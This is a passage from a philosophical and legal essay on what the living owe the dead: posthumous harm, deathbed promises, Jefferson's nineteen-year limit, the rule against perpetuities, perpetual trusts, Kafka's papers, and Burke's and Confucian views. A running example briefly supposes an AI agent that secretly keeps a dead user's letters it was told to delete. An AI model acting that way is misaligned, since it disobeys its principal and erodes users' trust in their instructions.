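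So Asker prefers a principle that accounts for changes of mind: an event harms someone if it frustrates a desire they haven't abandoned before the event. People who lose a desire through a stroke or death haven't abandoned it, so the principle still counts Zed's desire after he dies, but not the desire Brandt's son had before he changed his mind. The principle also fits how we treat wills, since a later will replaces an earlier one even if the earlier one said "no matter what".

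Boonin thinks it is ad hoc to distinguish between abandoning a desire and losing it. Heathwood imagines that the boy lost interest in roller coasters because he hit his head. It still seems that we can ignore his old wish on his fiftieth birthday. But Andy also lost his desire through a brain injury, and his old wish does seem to matter. Perhaps the difference is that we can ask the man of fifty what he wants now, whereas Andy no longer has any view that could compete with his old one. If so, the dead are more like Andy, because they have no current views either.

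Douglas Portmore has a different worry. Someone might keep switching between the two poems for his funeral and happen to die on a day when he favours one of them. It seems arbitrary that the day of his death should decide which reading would harm him. Asker answers that the principle needs to identify only some cases of posthumous harm. That is enough to show that posthumous harm exists, but it doesn't help an executor who finds two contradictory notes choose between the poems.

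### Real harms that nobody needs to prevent

The last reply to Brandt does the most damage to the case for honouring the wishes of the dead, although it grants that later events can harm them. It relies on the bias towards the future, which leads Parfit's patient to prefer a longer agony that is over to a shorter one still to come. If this preference is rational, missing the roller coaster can be a harm and the man of fifty can still be right to ignore it, because the harm falls on the six-year-old who wanted the ride, and that part of his life is over.

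Maria's daughter could accept everything Pitcher says about the living Maria and still order the griefbot. Zed's survivors could reason the same way about his wish for cremation, which is why Heathwood warns that "posthumous harm, while real, may no longer matter".

Defenders can reply that past harms still matter somewhat. But then the boy's old wish must also matter somewhat, which gives his family a small reason to put him on a roller coaster at fifty, even though he is now reluctant. It is hard to accept Zed's claim without also giving the boy's a little weight.

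A philosopher can believe that the dead can be harmed without thinking that this is the reason to keep their wishes. Heathwood lists Dale Dorsey among those who think that frustrated desires can harm the dead. Yet in *Friendship and the Wishes of the Dead*, Dorsey (2022) asks why a dead person's preference for an outcome should be a reason to bring it about, especially when there are other reasons to do the opposite. He argues that the answer does not lie in the dead person's well-being or interests.

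### Why the living keep wills

Partridge's example is Alfred Nobel. Nobel cared about science, literature and peace for their own sake, and he could imagine a world that went on without him. He put his fortune into a prize because he expected later people to respect his will, as he was prepared to respect other people's. Partridge agrees that Nobel's life would have been no different if his family had spent the money on hospitals and orphanages instead.

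The damage would have been to people who were still alive. Anyone who overturns a will on the ground that its maker is beyond harm has less reason to expect others to keep theirs. If this became common, people would learn not to rely on promises made to the dying. They would lose the satisfaction, while alive, of providing for people and causes that would outlast them. Many wouldn't make such provision at all, and Nobel might never have founded the prize.

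This argument covers wishes that are hard to accommodate in theories of posthumous harm. Nobel's wish for world peace had as little to do with his own life as the wish for the stranger's recovery does in Parfit's example. But the argument still applies if people want to know that their money will go to such causes and will give less when they don't trust the arrangement.

One commenter on an online essay about duties to the past suggests that people earn and invest partly for the chance to leave a durable legacy, such as the Rockefeller Foundation. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, dismisses such arguments, calling the idea that children need the prospect of a bequest to treat their parents well "a perversity only an economist could conjure up". Lam also points to evidence that foundations with a closing date do more good than perpetual ones. That evidence weighs against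 wishes that last forever, but less against a will that the executor can carry out in a year. Neither Partridge nor Lam measures how much less people would save or give if they trusted wills less.

Taylor argues that a hospital that respects a living patient's autonomy should record her wishes about her body with the intention of following them. Critics ask why following them would matter if nobody can harm or wrong her once she is dead. A possible answer is that a hospital that habitually ignores such records can't sincerely intend to follow them. But this explains why the hospital needs a reliable practice, not why it should follow any one patient's instructions after her death.

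A more immediate reason is the distress that survivors may feel. If Zed's sister knew what he wanted, burying him may distress her for years. The legal scholar Don Herzog, whose book Williams (2018) reviews, thinks that sceptics can't easily explain this distress. Relatives mind when a train tears apart the body of someone they loved, and Herzog argues that the sceptic can only call this a brute psychological fact. He thinks the obvious explanation is that the relatives believe the dead person has been harmed. The distress would be real even if this belief were false, so a sceptic can still treat it as a reason to respect the dead. But if sceptics convinced everybody, they would remove one of their own reasons for doing so.

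That reason also stops applying once the people who would be upset have died. Peter Shaffer's play *Amadeus* presents the composer Antonio Salieri as Mozart's jealous murderer. If it is wrong to portray him this way, the reason can't be that it upsets his children, who died long before the play was written.

### A promise on a desert island

The usual test for this kind of view is a case that leaves out the practice, the survivors and the public. In Jan Narveson's version of an example by Roderick Firth, you and Jones are marooned on a desert island, where Jones takes up growing flowers. He falls ill and asks you to look after them when he is dead. You promise, though you don't care about flowers, and Jones dies. Nobody will ever find out whether you kept your word, and watering the flowers will make no one happier.

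Many people think you still owe it to Jones to water the flowers. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on well-being, seem unable to account for this. Smart (1956) helps to explain their options with A. K. Stout's distinction between two senses of the question "What if everyone did that?" It may mean that breaking this promise will probably cause other people to break theirs. On the island it won't, so the question is irrelevant in that sense, and a utilitarian can simply accept that you may let the flowers die. Or the question may be hypothetical, meaning that a world in which everyone broke such promises would be worse, even if your breach does nothing to bring it about.

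The hypothetical version gives the intuitive answer about Jones, but it requires you to spend your mornings watering flowers because of a collapse of trust that is not going to happen. The prospect of that collapse can't be what makes neglecting *these* flowers wrong.

Other utilitarian replies concern the sort of person who makes the promise. Partridge concedes that conscientious people don't think about the social order when they keep their word to the dead. They think they owe it to poor George, or ask what their father would have said. Partridge thinks these are the right thoughts to have, but he justifies them by asking what kind of society we would choose to live in. People who keep promises without checking for witnesses are more useful to each other than people who check. So we have reason to raise people who don't check, and a person like that, if stranded with Jones's flowers, will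 water them. This explains why we would think well of the person who waters the flowers, but it doesn't give Jones a complaint against someone who lets them die.

Suppose someone promises Jones on his deathbed to water his flowers, then breaks the promise. Lam doubts that this gives Jones a complaint. If we set aside what the breach shows about the promise-breaker's character, Lam thinks, it isn't clear that any sense of harm to the dead remains. Lam also notes that deathbed promises are no more absolute than other promises. A parent who has promised a child some sweets needn't do something seriously wrong to get them, and someone who has promised to water Jones's flowers needn't give them the last of the drinking water.

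Utilitarians often explain promises by the assurance they provide. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, objects that this explanation implies a duty to make promises whenever keeping them would do the most good overall. Someone nursing the dying, for example, might have to go from patient to patient promising to do useful things. The island case adds another problem, because Jones had his assurance when he died and nothing you do afterwards can take it back. A utilitarian might therefore approve of making him the promise and breaking it after his death.

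Taylor argues that none of the four main theories of promising, based on authority, trust, assurance and reliance, shows that we have to keep our promises to people who are now dead. He thinks breaking one may still wrong the living. On the island nobody else is alive, so he should presumably say that you wrong nobody. For anyone who can't accept that, the example is evidence that Jones has some claim of his own, or at least that promises bind us for reasons other than their effects.

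### Treating the past as we hope to be treated

Austin Chen's *What We Owe the Past*, the essay that prompted the comment about the Rockefeller Foundation, applies a similar argument to people's values as well as their property. Chen imagines a conservationist who leaves a trust fund for the rainforests. By 2100 her grandchildren care only about cuteness. They have stocked the Earth with six kinds of cute animals, including puppies, kittens and pandas, and have spent her fund on exterminating nearly everything else. Chen thinks we owe past people something, but within limits. He recommends looking for ways to honour them that take little money or effort, such as visiting their graves, upholding their wills or supporting their children.

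Chen also applies the idea to himself, and his answer is nearly the opposite of Brandt's. When he was confirmed as a Catholic at seventeen, he committed to attending mass every week. At twenty-seven his relationship with the church was more complicated, but he still went at least 95 per cent of the time. He enjoyed some of it, and he also wanted his thirty-seven-year-old self to take seriously the commitments he was making at twenty-seven.

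A footnote describes this as a bargain between the stages of a life, in which each stage gains some control over later ones by granting some to earlier ones. One commenter extends the bargain to generations, using timeless decision theory, which says people should choose as if they were also deciding what everyone who reasons like them will do. People in the past had more reason to consider our preferences if they expected us to honour theirs. Another commenter thinks the mechanism is less exotic. He wouldn't expect the way he treated his elders to affect how his children later treated him if they couldn't see it. That seems right in ordinary families, and it leads back to Partridge, because a good example encourages other people only if they know about it.

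Several commenters reject the conclusion. Some of their objections are these:

- The example is loaded. Most readers sympathise with conservation, and it would be less persuasive if the dead woman had loved cuteness and her descendants had wanted to save the rainforest.
- Honouring other people's wishes is a roundabout way to advance your own. It may be more effective to work on your goals now, or to persuade others that they are worth pursuing.
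- A vow can outlive the facts behind it. Someone who promises at twenty to support a charity may learn at thirty that it does harm, and the younger self would never have made the vow with that knowledge.

Chen answers the first objection by saying that he chose cuteness because it *is* strange and unsympathetic, as many present-day attitudes would be to people in the past. The objection about outdated facts is harder to dismiss for the dead than for the living. Chen at twenty-seven can ask himself whether he would have been persuaded at seventeen, because he was once that person, but nobody can ask the conservationist.

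Another commenter supports Chen with a more everyday case. A friend who is out of town asks you to mow an elderly neighbour's lawn and will never find out whether you did. You mow it, and the friend dies the next day. The commenter asks whether you would have had less reason to mow the lawn if you had known the friend would die. The case is effective because the friend wouldn't have found out even if they had lived. It resembles Feinberg's argument about slander, and Partridge would have to say that your reason comes from something other than the friend's interest in the lawn, whether the friend lives or dies.

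Katja Grace treats the dispute partly as a choice between definitions. We can say that a preference is satisfied only if the person is alive at the time, or we can leave that condition out, and both definitions are consistent. Her case for leaving it out compares time with space. People care whether there is milk in the fridge before they open the door, and whether a brother in another city is alive. If preferences can concern places where we are absent, this suggests they can also concern times when we are absent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the person who wants the milk still exists and may later be affected by whether it is there. Grace also points out that the boundaries of a person are vague, so a rule that depends on exactly when someone stops existing makes a lot depend on a matter of definition.

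She separates caring about people's preferences from trading with them. In trade, it helps to be able to offer to satisfy as many of the other person's preferences as possible, including those about the distant future. A woman may do more for you today if you can credibly promise to tend her garden after she dies. That gives you a reason to be someone who keeps such promises, whether or not tending the garden benefits her by then.

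### When millions of people make the same arrangement

Applying Partridge's and Smart's arguments to Maria's agent is an inference, since neither was writing about AI agents. On the island, one person secretly breaks one promise, whereas an AI system with millions of users is likely to treat similar instructions in similar ways whenever a user dies. Maria's daughter may never discover that the agent kept the letters it was supposed to delete. But if the system does the same in thousands of estates, somebody will probably find out, perhaps through a lawsuit or a former employee. Every living user would then have reason to doubt that their own instructions will be followed.

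Living users can also test the system in advance. They can ask what it will do with their diaries, or see whether it will imitate someone who left instructions not to be imitated, much as van Kempen and colleagues asked two chatbots to impersonate the dead. The company would have to mislead living people to keep secret a policy of ignoring such instructions, and that would wrong them whether or not the dead can be wronged.

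The argument has less force where people don't yet expect anything. Few users can have settled beliefs about what an AI agent will do after their death, and a company that promises nothing betrays no one's trust. Much therefore depends on what the company tells people when they write their instructions. If Maria's provider had said from the start that standing payments end twenty years after a death, stopping the chapel's money then would give other users no reason for alarm, but they would have reason if it had said the payments would last "for ever".

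This view also gives little protection to wishes that Maria never communicated. Suppose the agent finds a line in her old diary saying she would hate to have her recipes published. On Pitcher's view, publishing them might harm her as much as if she had told the agent not to. But living people who use agents rely on them to follow instructions and perhaps to use some general discretion. They don't necessarily expect an agent to search their diaries for further instructions, and some would be appalled if it did.

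Maria's refusal of a voice clone is different, because she gave it as an instruction. If the company overrides it for her grieving daughter, other users will learn that a relative's distress can override their refusals too. The company could announce such an exception in advance, and people who disliked it could take their recordings elsewhere. Making the exception after Maria had died relying on the original rule would be harder to justify.

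## The view that the living should not be ruled by the dead

Honoring a dead person's wishes burdens the people alive at the time. If Maria's agent pays her chapel for two hundred years, her heirs will go without that money every year, and most of them will never have met her. The best-known objection to arrangements like this began as an argument about whether a nation can bind its descendants.

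### Nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, wrote a letter, now published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, that started from a principle he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces without using it up. Jefferson concluded that a farmer's right to his land ends when he dies, and the land goes back to society. The farmer's children may inherit it, but only because the law allows it, not because he had a natural right to leave it to them.

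Nobody, therefore, has a natural right to burden the land with debts for whoever comes next. A man who could do that might use up the produce of several generations in his lifetime, and then the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of nations, since a nation's rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

To work out how long a nation can bind itself, he first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt lasting 34 years, and at 54 a debt lasting one. Real generations overlap, so he looked instead for the date by which most of the adults who had agreed to a debt would be dead. He used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died:

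1. Suppose that 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. The society will always have 617,703 members.
2. Of these, 348,417 will be over 21.
3. Half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months.
4. To the nearest whole number, that is 19 years.

Because this imagined population never grows, people who were too young to agree to the debt become half of the adults on that same date. In a growing country, they would reach half sooner. With today's longer lives, the method would give a longer period.

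Jefferson applied the limit to constitutions and ordinary laws as well as debts. He answered the objection that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike by pointing out that factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal, so a law that expires is easier to manage than one that needs repealing. He also applied his principle to property that people had given permanently to churches, hospitals and colleges. In his view, a legislature could authorise such gifts only for its own time, which would end Maria's chapel payments.

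Thomas Paine made a similar argument in *Rights of Man* (1791), against the idea that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation for all time. He called rule by the dead "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies", in a passage Lam quotes. Paine held that no generation owns the ones that follow, just as no man owns another.

James Madison replied in February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that if the earth is nature's gift to the living, their title covers only the earth in its natural state. He argued that people who benefit from improvements made by the dead owe something in return, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling a conquest, benefit people not yet born as well as the living, and Madison thought the debt the United States then owed might be mainly for the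 benefit of posterity. In his view, nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. Madison wanted to ensure that the living did not owe more than they had received, though he thought few of the burdens on nations would pass even that test.

Madison also foresaw trouble if every law lapsed on a fixed date. Most property rights depend on law, so they would lapse too, and people who wanted to renew them would fight those who wanted to redistribute the property. He preferred to treat silence as consent, so that a law would stay in force unless people actively objected to it. Even so, he wanted the United States to announce Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens.

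Madison's argument from improvements is a good answer to the claim that the living owe the dead nothing, but it supports less control than it may seem to. A debt ends when it is repaid. A landowner who drained a marsh in 1790 might have had a claim on the next few people to farm it, but hardly one to choose their religion or to collect from their descendants for ever.

### Lives in being and twenty-one years

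English judges had been limiting the power of dead landowners for centuries before Jefferson wrote. A statute of 1285 allowed landowners to create a fee tail, which passed land down the family line and stopped each heir from selling it. Dukeminier and Krier's *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (2003) describes the long contest that followed. Judges approved a sham lawsuit that let heirs escape the restriction, landowners' lawyers found new devices, and the judges responded with the rule against perpetuities. The rule began with the Duke of Norfolk's Case in the 1680s and took about 150 years to reach its final form.

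The rule applies to gifts that depend on an uncertain event, such as a gift to whichever grandchildren are alive when their parents die. Lawyers say such a gift *vests* when it is no longer uncertain who will get it. In its traditional form, the rule works like this:

1. Find the date on which the gift took effect. For a will, this is the date of death.
2. Identify the people alive on that date whose lives affect how the gift turns out.
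3. The limit is 21 years after the last of them dies.
4. If there is any possibility that the gift could vest after that limit, it is void from the start.

Suppose a will takes effect in 2026 and the youngest relevant living person is a granddaughter aged one. If she outlives the others and dies at 90, in about 2115, adding 21 years gives a limit of about 2136, or 110 years after the will took effect.

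The fourth step used to defeat sensible gifts. In a standard example, a man leaves a fund to a woman of seventy for life, then to her children for their lives, then to the grandchildren who are still alive. The law assumed that the woman could have another child, who might outlive everyone then living by more than 21 years. So the gift to the grandchildren failed, even though she was not going to have another child. Many US states later decided to wait and see what happened, and about half adopted a uniform statute that allows a flat 90 years as an alternative. For the will of 2026, the 90 years would end in 2116.

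The original period is long, but it had a reason. A father could judge which of his living relatives were fit to manage the family land, and the courts were willing to respect his judgement, but he knew nothing about people who weren't yet born. The extra 21 years covered the next generation's childhood. Dukeminier and Krier object that a fixed number of years hides this reasoning and makes the limit look like something a legislature can change at will.

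### When a purpose fails

Charitable trusts can last for ever, so courts need another way to deal with instructions that no longer make sense. Under the doctrine of cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", they can redirect a charitable gift to a purpose close to the original. Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, left his fortune in trust for a school for poor white orphan boys. As Lam explains, the school can no longer turn away children who aren't white, but the money must still go to a school.

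In *Dead Hand Control* (2025), a review for the legal site Jotwell, the law professor Adam Hirsch sets out when courts may change the terms a charity's founder set. The original purpose must have become impossible or impractical, and the founder must have had a "general charitable intent", meaning that they would rather see the terms change than see the money go back to their heirs. Courts tend to find this intent even where it is improbable, as with founders who were convinced segregationists. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law for US states, courts presume this intent, and heirs may try to disprove it only during the first 21 years.

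Courts don't always preserve a gift when its terms can't be carried out. Augustus Bacon, a US senator, left land to the city of Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people. After the US Supreme Court ruled in *Evans v. Newton* (1966) that the park could not stay segregated, the Georgia courts decided that Bacon would have preferred no park to an integrated one. In *Evans v. Abney* (1970) the Supreme Court let the land go to his heirs.

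Lam objects that courts applying cy-près never consider whether the money could do more good elsewhere. If a university has a large gift for research into parapsychology and a tiny one for research into antibiotic resistance, the law provides no grounds for redirecting the larger gift as long as the parapsychology research remains lawful and possible.

### A marriage, a son and a house

However recently someone died, a court can strike out a condition in their will if its effect on a living person would be contrary to public policy. In *Maddox v. Maddox* (1854), a Virginia man had left property to his niece on condition that she remain a member of the Society of Friends (Quakers). In practice, she could keep it only by marrying another Quaker, and few eligible Quaker men lived in her area. The court held the condition void because it restricted her freedom to marry too severely.

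But courts tolerate a good deal of pressure. In a case Lam cites, *In re Estate of Feinberg* (2009), a Chicago dentist arranged for any descendant who married outside the Jewish faith to be treated as though they had died before him. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, partly because it applied only once, when his widow died. By then his grandchildren had already married, so it could not keep influencing their choices.

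Other legal systems reserve part of the estate for close relatives, whatever the will says. In Germany a disinherited child can generally claim money worth half of what they would have received without a will. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice upheld such a claim by the adopted son of a British man who had lived in Germany for decades. The man had chosen English law, which would have given the son no such share, but the court refused to apply it on this point. Lam quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that people have had nearly complete freedom to leave property as they like only twice in recorded history, in republican Rome and in English law. The American habit of treating this freedom as a natural part of ownership is therefore unusual.

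Courts can also refuse to let an executor destroy valuable property. Louise Johnston's will directed her executor to demolish her house in St Louis, sell the land and add the proceeds to her estate. The house and land were worth about $40,000, but after the cost of demolition the bare land would have brought her estate only $650. Her neighbours sued, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust Co.* (1975) a Missouri appeals court stopped the demolition, finding that it would hurt the neighbours, the heirs and the city and benefit nobody. Johnston could probably have demolished the house herself while she was alive, but she would then have borne the loss and could have changed her mind, whereas the loss from an instruction in a will falls entirely on other people.

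### Kafka's papers

Franz Kafka died in June 1924, having published a few short books. His friend Max Brod searched his desk and found two notes Kafka had written to him. One asked Brod to burn every diary, manuscript, letter and drawing without reading it. The other exempted a few published works but asked him to burn the rest. Brod instead published *The Trial* in 1925, *The Castle* in 1926 and *Amerika* in 1927.

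Brod also published Kafka's notes, together with a defence. He wrote that Kafka had once shown him such a request and that he had told Kafka he would not carry it out. Brod argued that if Kafka had been wholly serious, he should have chosen someone else. This defence is a claim about what Kafka really wanted, so it doesn't rely on the sceptical view. It depends on Brod's own account of a private conversation. Kafka had burned papers of his own before, which might mean that he was serious about destroying his work or that he could have burned these too if he had really wanted to.

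A follower of Jefferson can defend Brod more simply, by arguing that the papers belonged to the living once Kafka was dead and that the living were better off with *The Trial*. The St Louis case gives this some support, but nobody's privacy depended on the demolition of Johnston's house, while Kafka's letters and diaries exposed him and the people he wrote about. Burning the novels is harder to defend on privacy grounds, so the strongest sceptical position would have been to publish them and destroy the letters.

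Under Madison's principle, people who benefit from what the dead have made owe it to them to follow their wishes. This has a strange result for Kafka's readers, who would all have an obligation they cannot meet, because nobody can enjoy *The Trial* and also carry out his wish to have it burned.

Brod took the papers to Palestine in 1939. He left them to his secretary, Esther Hoffe, with instructions about placing his literary estate in a public library or archive. After she died, her daughters claimed the papers as their own. In 2016 Israel's Supreme Court awarded them to the National Library of Israel, relying on Brod's will. The court enforced Brod's wishes about papers that Kafka, in his notes, had asked to have destroyed.

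Brod could at least publish the manuscripts first and argue about it afterwards. If he had burned them, nobody could have reversed the decision, and Maria's agent could delete her letters in seconds.

### Trusts that never end

Over the past forty years, most US states have abandoned or greatly weakened the rule against perpetuities, largely because of a change in federal tax law. The federal estate tax applies to property that people pass on when they die. Wealthy families used to avoid it with trusts that gave each generation only the income for life, so nobody had anything to pass on. In 1986 Congress closed this loophole with a tax on transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted the first million dollars each person put in trust. The exemption lasted as long as state law allowed the trust to last, so a longer trust now meant less tax.

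Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin already allowed perpetual trusts in 1986, but hardly anyone had created one. After the tax change, trust business began moving to these states, and banks and lawyers elsewhere asked for similar laws. Delaware followed in 1995. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, count twenty states that allowed perpetual trusts by the end of 2004.

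They also measured how much money moved, using the reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators to compare states before and after abolition with states that had kept the rule. Abolition raised a state's trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20 per cent. This implies that by 2003 roughly $100 billion, about a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports, had moved to the seventeen states that abolished the rule during the period they studied. Only states that didn't tax the income of trusts from outside the state gained any business, which is further evidence that the donors were mainly interested in tax.

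The limits have kept getting longer. According to the online estate-planning company Trust & Will, South Dakota and Alaska have no limit, Texas allows 300 years, Nevada 365, and Florida and Wyoming 1,000. Florida's limit was previously 360 years. Hirsch told Dukeminier he was certain the legislature had picked that number arbitrarily, and Dukeminier and Krier repeat a rumour that it had multiplied the uniform statute's 90 years by four. In May 2025 Minnesota raised its limit from 90 years to 500, according to Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota’s dynasty trust law in 2025*. A trust created there in 2026 could last until 2526, compared with 2136 in the earlier example. These trusts have attractions besides tax, and the law firm page *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* gives the example of families who want to keep a farm.

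The federal exemption has also grown, to $15 million per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trusts* (2026). In *Taxing Dynasties*, Brian Galle and colleagues estimate that trusts permanently exempt from these taxes now hold at least $4.5 trillion, and the Congressional Research Service gives $6.1 trillion or more as the likelier figure from their work. Both estimates cover all the wealth in such trusts, whereas the earlier $100 billion figure covered only money that had moved between states because of abolition.

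Dukeminier and Krier cautiously infer that few people had a strong wish to control distant descendants, since people rarely created perpetual trusts before there was a tax reason to do so. But the old rule may already have been unpopular, and perhaps nobody had thought it worth repealing. Either way, legislatures hardly discussed whether the dead *should* have this power. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* (2023) treats perpetual trusts as a return of the problem that the fee tail once posed. Some donors do care about their bloodline, however. TaxProf Blog's *A New Feudalism* (2023) summarises work by Eric Kades, who interviewed lawyers for very rich families and found clients who set up trusts to enrich their descendants for as long as there are any.

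### The case for the donors

The usual argument for letting people control their property after death is that a bequest is like a gift. I can give you my watch today on condition that you look after my dog. I can also arrange to give it to you later, including after my death. You can always refuse, so the condition takes nothing from you.

Lam replies that this assumes its own conclusion, that people still own things after they die. If I sell a watch this year, I can't give it to you next year, and death may end ownership just as a sale does. He adds that we already think this way about other powers. Nobody may leave instructions for casting a vote in every future election, and a factory owner can't bind the company to make its products in her home town forever. The comparison with voting is strong, but the one with business is weaker, because Hershey put his company under the control of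 a trust that still has to serve his school.

Lewis Simes, a law professor who defended the rule against perpetuities, argued that the freedom to leave property is itself a reason to limit that freedom, because if one generation ties up all its capital forever, later generations will have nothing to leave except what they save from their own income. Lam imagines the extreme case, in which all the rich order the state to keep their wealth untouched after they die, and eventually no living person controls any property.

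Thomas Gallanis, whose objections Dukeminier and Krier report, doubts that future people would all prefer to own the money outright, since a trust can protect those who manage money badly, have creditors or are about to divorce. He also points out that fairness between present and future owners leaves out everyone who will never inherit anything. Modern perpetual trusts can be flexible, since many allow each generation to redistribute its share among the family or end that part of the trust. Perpetual trusts also can't be faulted for making land unsaleable, because trustees can nearly always sell what they hold and reinvest the money.

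Lam's essay for a general audience, *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead*, argues that the living should not be ruled by the dead and calls honouring their wishes vain and narcissistic. Capital Research Center's *What We Owe the Dead* (2018) defends charitable donors against this essay. It replies that it is more arrogant for the living to assume they know better, because they may have more evidence than the dead but not more wisdom. It also argues that a foundation that ignores its founder breaks a promise between generations.

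A donor with a broad purpose, such as educating orphans, may have understood something that trustees who follow current fashion have forgotten. But the instructions that cause trouble are usually specific. For these, evidence matters more than wisdom, and nobody in 1910 could know what a hospital would need in 2026.

In a further argument, Lam grants for the moment that ruining someone's life's work after their death is bad for them. In Lam's example, a man spends his life on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia, and his dying wish is to have his book published. People publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die because they avoid proper treatment. Lam argues that if making the man's work pointless harms him, making it deadly harms him at least as much. Since only the living can tell which will happen, Lam concludes that they should do whatever is best for the living, and that the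 man's wish is no reason to publish.

The example shows that the living must be free to refuse, but not that the wish counts for nothing. Suppose the book were a harmless volume of poems that cost the same to print as another equally good book. If ignoring his wish would be bad for him, as Lam has granted, that is a reason to print the poems. Lam can reject that reason only with his separate argument that the dead can't be harmed.

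### Why the weight of a wish falls

The law gives most wishes about property their greatest force soon after death. Maria's executor must pay her bequests even if her daughter could make better use of the money, and the beneficiaries don't have to show that they deserve it. But if Maria had left her daughter a share on the condition that the daughter divorce her husband, a court might well have struck out the condition at once. So a wish may have little force because it intrudes on someone's marriage, not only because time has passed.

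Two explanations of why time matters lead to different rules. Jefferson argued that people shouldn't have to live under an arrangement they never agreed to. On this view, all instructions should expire together, wise or foolish. The judges argued that nobody can plan sensibly for people and conditions they know nothing about. This suggests that detailed instructions should lapse before general ones, which is roughly how cy-près works. Hershey's school, for example, continued after his restriction to white boys was dropped.

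Even perpetual trusts partly fit the judges' explanation. Hirsch points out that while states were allowing private trusts to last longer, the law was also giving courts more power to change their terms when circumstances changed. He thinks the two developments are connected, since nobody would put up with centuries of outdated restrictions. So the money may stay in trust for 500 years without the settlor's detailed wishes lasting nearly as long. Lam would answer that the settlor can still decide who counts as a descendant and what they must do to be paid, and that descendants shouldn't need to go to court to escape these conditions.

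By these standards, Maria's chapel payments could continue as long as the chapel does, perhaps with an AI system as trustee. If the chapel closed, a court could send the money to a similar one nearby. Her refusal of a voice clone is harder to judge. It ties up no land or money, so Jefferson's complaint hardly applies, and it restricts a daughter Maria knew well rather than a remote descendant.

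## The view that the dead remain members of a community

Maria's instruction about her grandmother's songs is hard to treat as a personal wish, because the rule behind it would apply even if she had forgotten to mention it. We can explain why her agent should follow it only by looking at the group she belonged to. On a fourth view of what the living owe the dead, members of such a group have duties to one another, and some of these duties continue after a member dies.

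### Burke's partnership

The politician Edmund Burke gave this view its best-known European statement in 1790, in his book against the French Revolution. He accepted that society is a contract, but he thought it was a partnership whose aims take many generations to achieve, unlike an agreement to trade in pepper and coffee. The partners therefore include the dead and people not yet born. Thomas Paine replied in *Rights of Man*, asking what obligation could exist between "two nonentities" who can never meet, one already out of the world and the other not yet in it.

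Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends Burke's idea without Burke's reverence for custom. He concedes that "contract" is misleading, since nobody agreed to the terms and whoever breaks them is never around to answer the other party's complaint. He compares society to a marriage whose partners want the relationship itself to last. He bases the duties between generations on reciprocity, so no generation should impose a duty on another that it wouldn't accept itself. People who hope their descendants will value their projects should therefore take their predecessors' projects seriously.

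Dees thinks this duty is fairly weak. Later generations should take a morally sound tradition into account, and drop it only after considering what they would lose, but they don't have to follow it. He thinks the heritage of the Confederacy deserves no respect, and he doesn't count a practice only one generation old as a tradition. By these standards, the rule about the songs has a better claim to respect than a payment Maria set up herself.

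### Parents and ancestors

Burke wrote about nations, but the Confucian duty to the dead begins with one's own parents. In the Chinese Text Project's text of *Ji Yi*, a chapter of the ancient *Book of Rites*, a filial son keeps in mind his parents' aims, likings and wishes. Another Confucian classic, the *Doctrine of the Mean*, defines filial piety as skilfully carrying out the wishes of one's forefathers and continuing what they began.

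The duty doesn't require any belief that the dead are watching. Confucius advised people to revere ghosts and spirits but keep them at a distance. Goldin, in *The Consciousness of the Dead as a Philosophical Problem in Ancient China*, contrasts this with the older practice of finding out how spirits wanted people to behave. Confucius taught that people must work out their own obligations. In the Chinese Text Project's *Tan Gong II*, another chapter of the *Book of Rites*, his follower Zi-you admits that nobody has ever seen the dead eat the food set out for them. He thinks the offerings are made to keep people from turning away from their dead. This is close to Partridge's position, but the offerings maintain a relationship with particular parents, while Partridge was concerned with everyone's confidence in wills.

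The duty also does not require obedience. The same chapter describes a dying man, Chan Gan-xi, who told his son to make a large coffin and lay his two concubines in it, on either side of him. After he died, the son refused because burying the living with the dead was contrary to propriety. In another story, a dead man's wife and steward planned to bury some people alive to look after him. They gave up the plan when the dead man's brother said that nobody was better suited to the work than the two of them. Sacred Texts' *Filial Piety in Mourning for Parents*, a chapter of the *Classic of Filial Piety*, similarly limits grief. Mourners may eat after three days, so that the living are not harmed on account of the dead, and mourning ends within three years.

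In the *Book of Rites*, Confucius also says that treating the dead as entirely dead shows a lack of affection and treating them as entirely alive shows a lack of wisdom, a remark that critics of griefbots might like. The vessels placed in graves therefore looked complete but didn't work. He approved of straw figures in graves but condemned wooden ones because he feared they might lead to the burial of real people, a danger that chatbots don't pose.

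African philosophers have described membership that fades. John Mbiti, a Kenyan, called the recently dead the "living-dead". They belong to the family, which speaks to them and gives them food and drink, as long as somebody alive remembers them by name, which he put at four or five generations. When the last person who knew them dies, they leave the family and join the nameless spirits. Other African philosophers have criticised Mbiti for generalising about many peoples. Kwasi Wiredu, writing about the Akan of Ghana, thought the most pressing duty to the ancestors was to leave the land in good condition for people not yet born.

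Someone who doesn't believe that ancestors survive can't simply adopt Mbiti's account. De Baets (2023), in *The posthumous dignity of dead persons*, offers a secular alternative. He argues that the living, the unborn and the roughly 100 billion dead form one moral community because each generation hands its heritage to the next. In his view, the dead have no rights, and strictly speaking we can't harm them, but they have a dignity that calls for respect and protection. His evidence is that people nearly everywhere treat the dead with respect and are outraged when others don't. This shows that the attitude is widespread but doesn't establish that it is correct. De Baets also thinks that society benefits most from these duties, which again makes his view similar to Partridge's.

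### Squandered sacrifices

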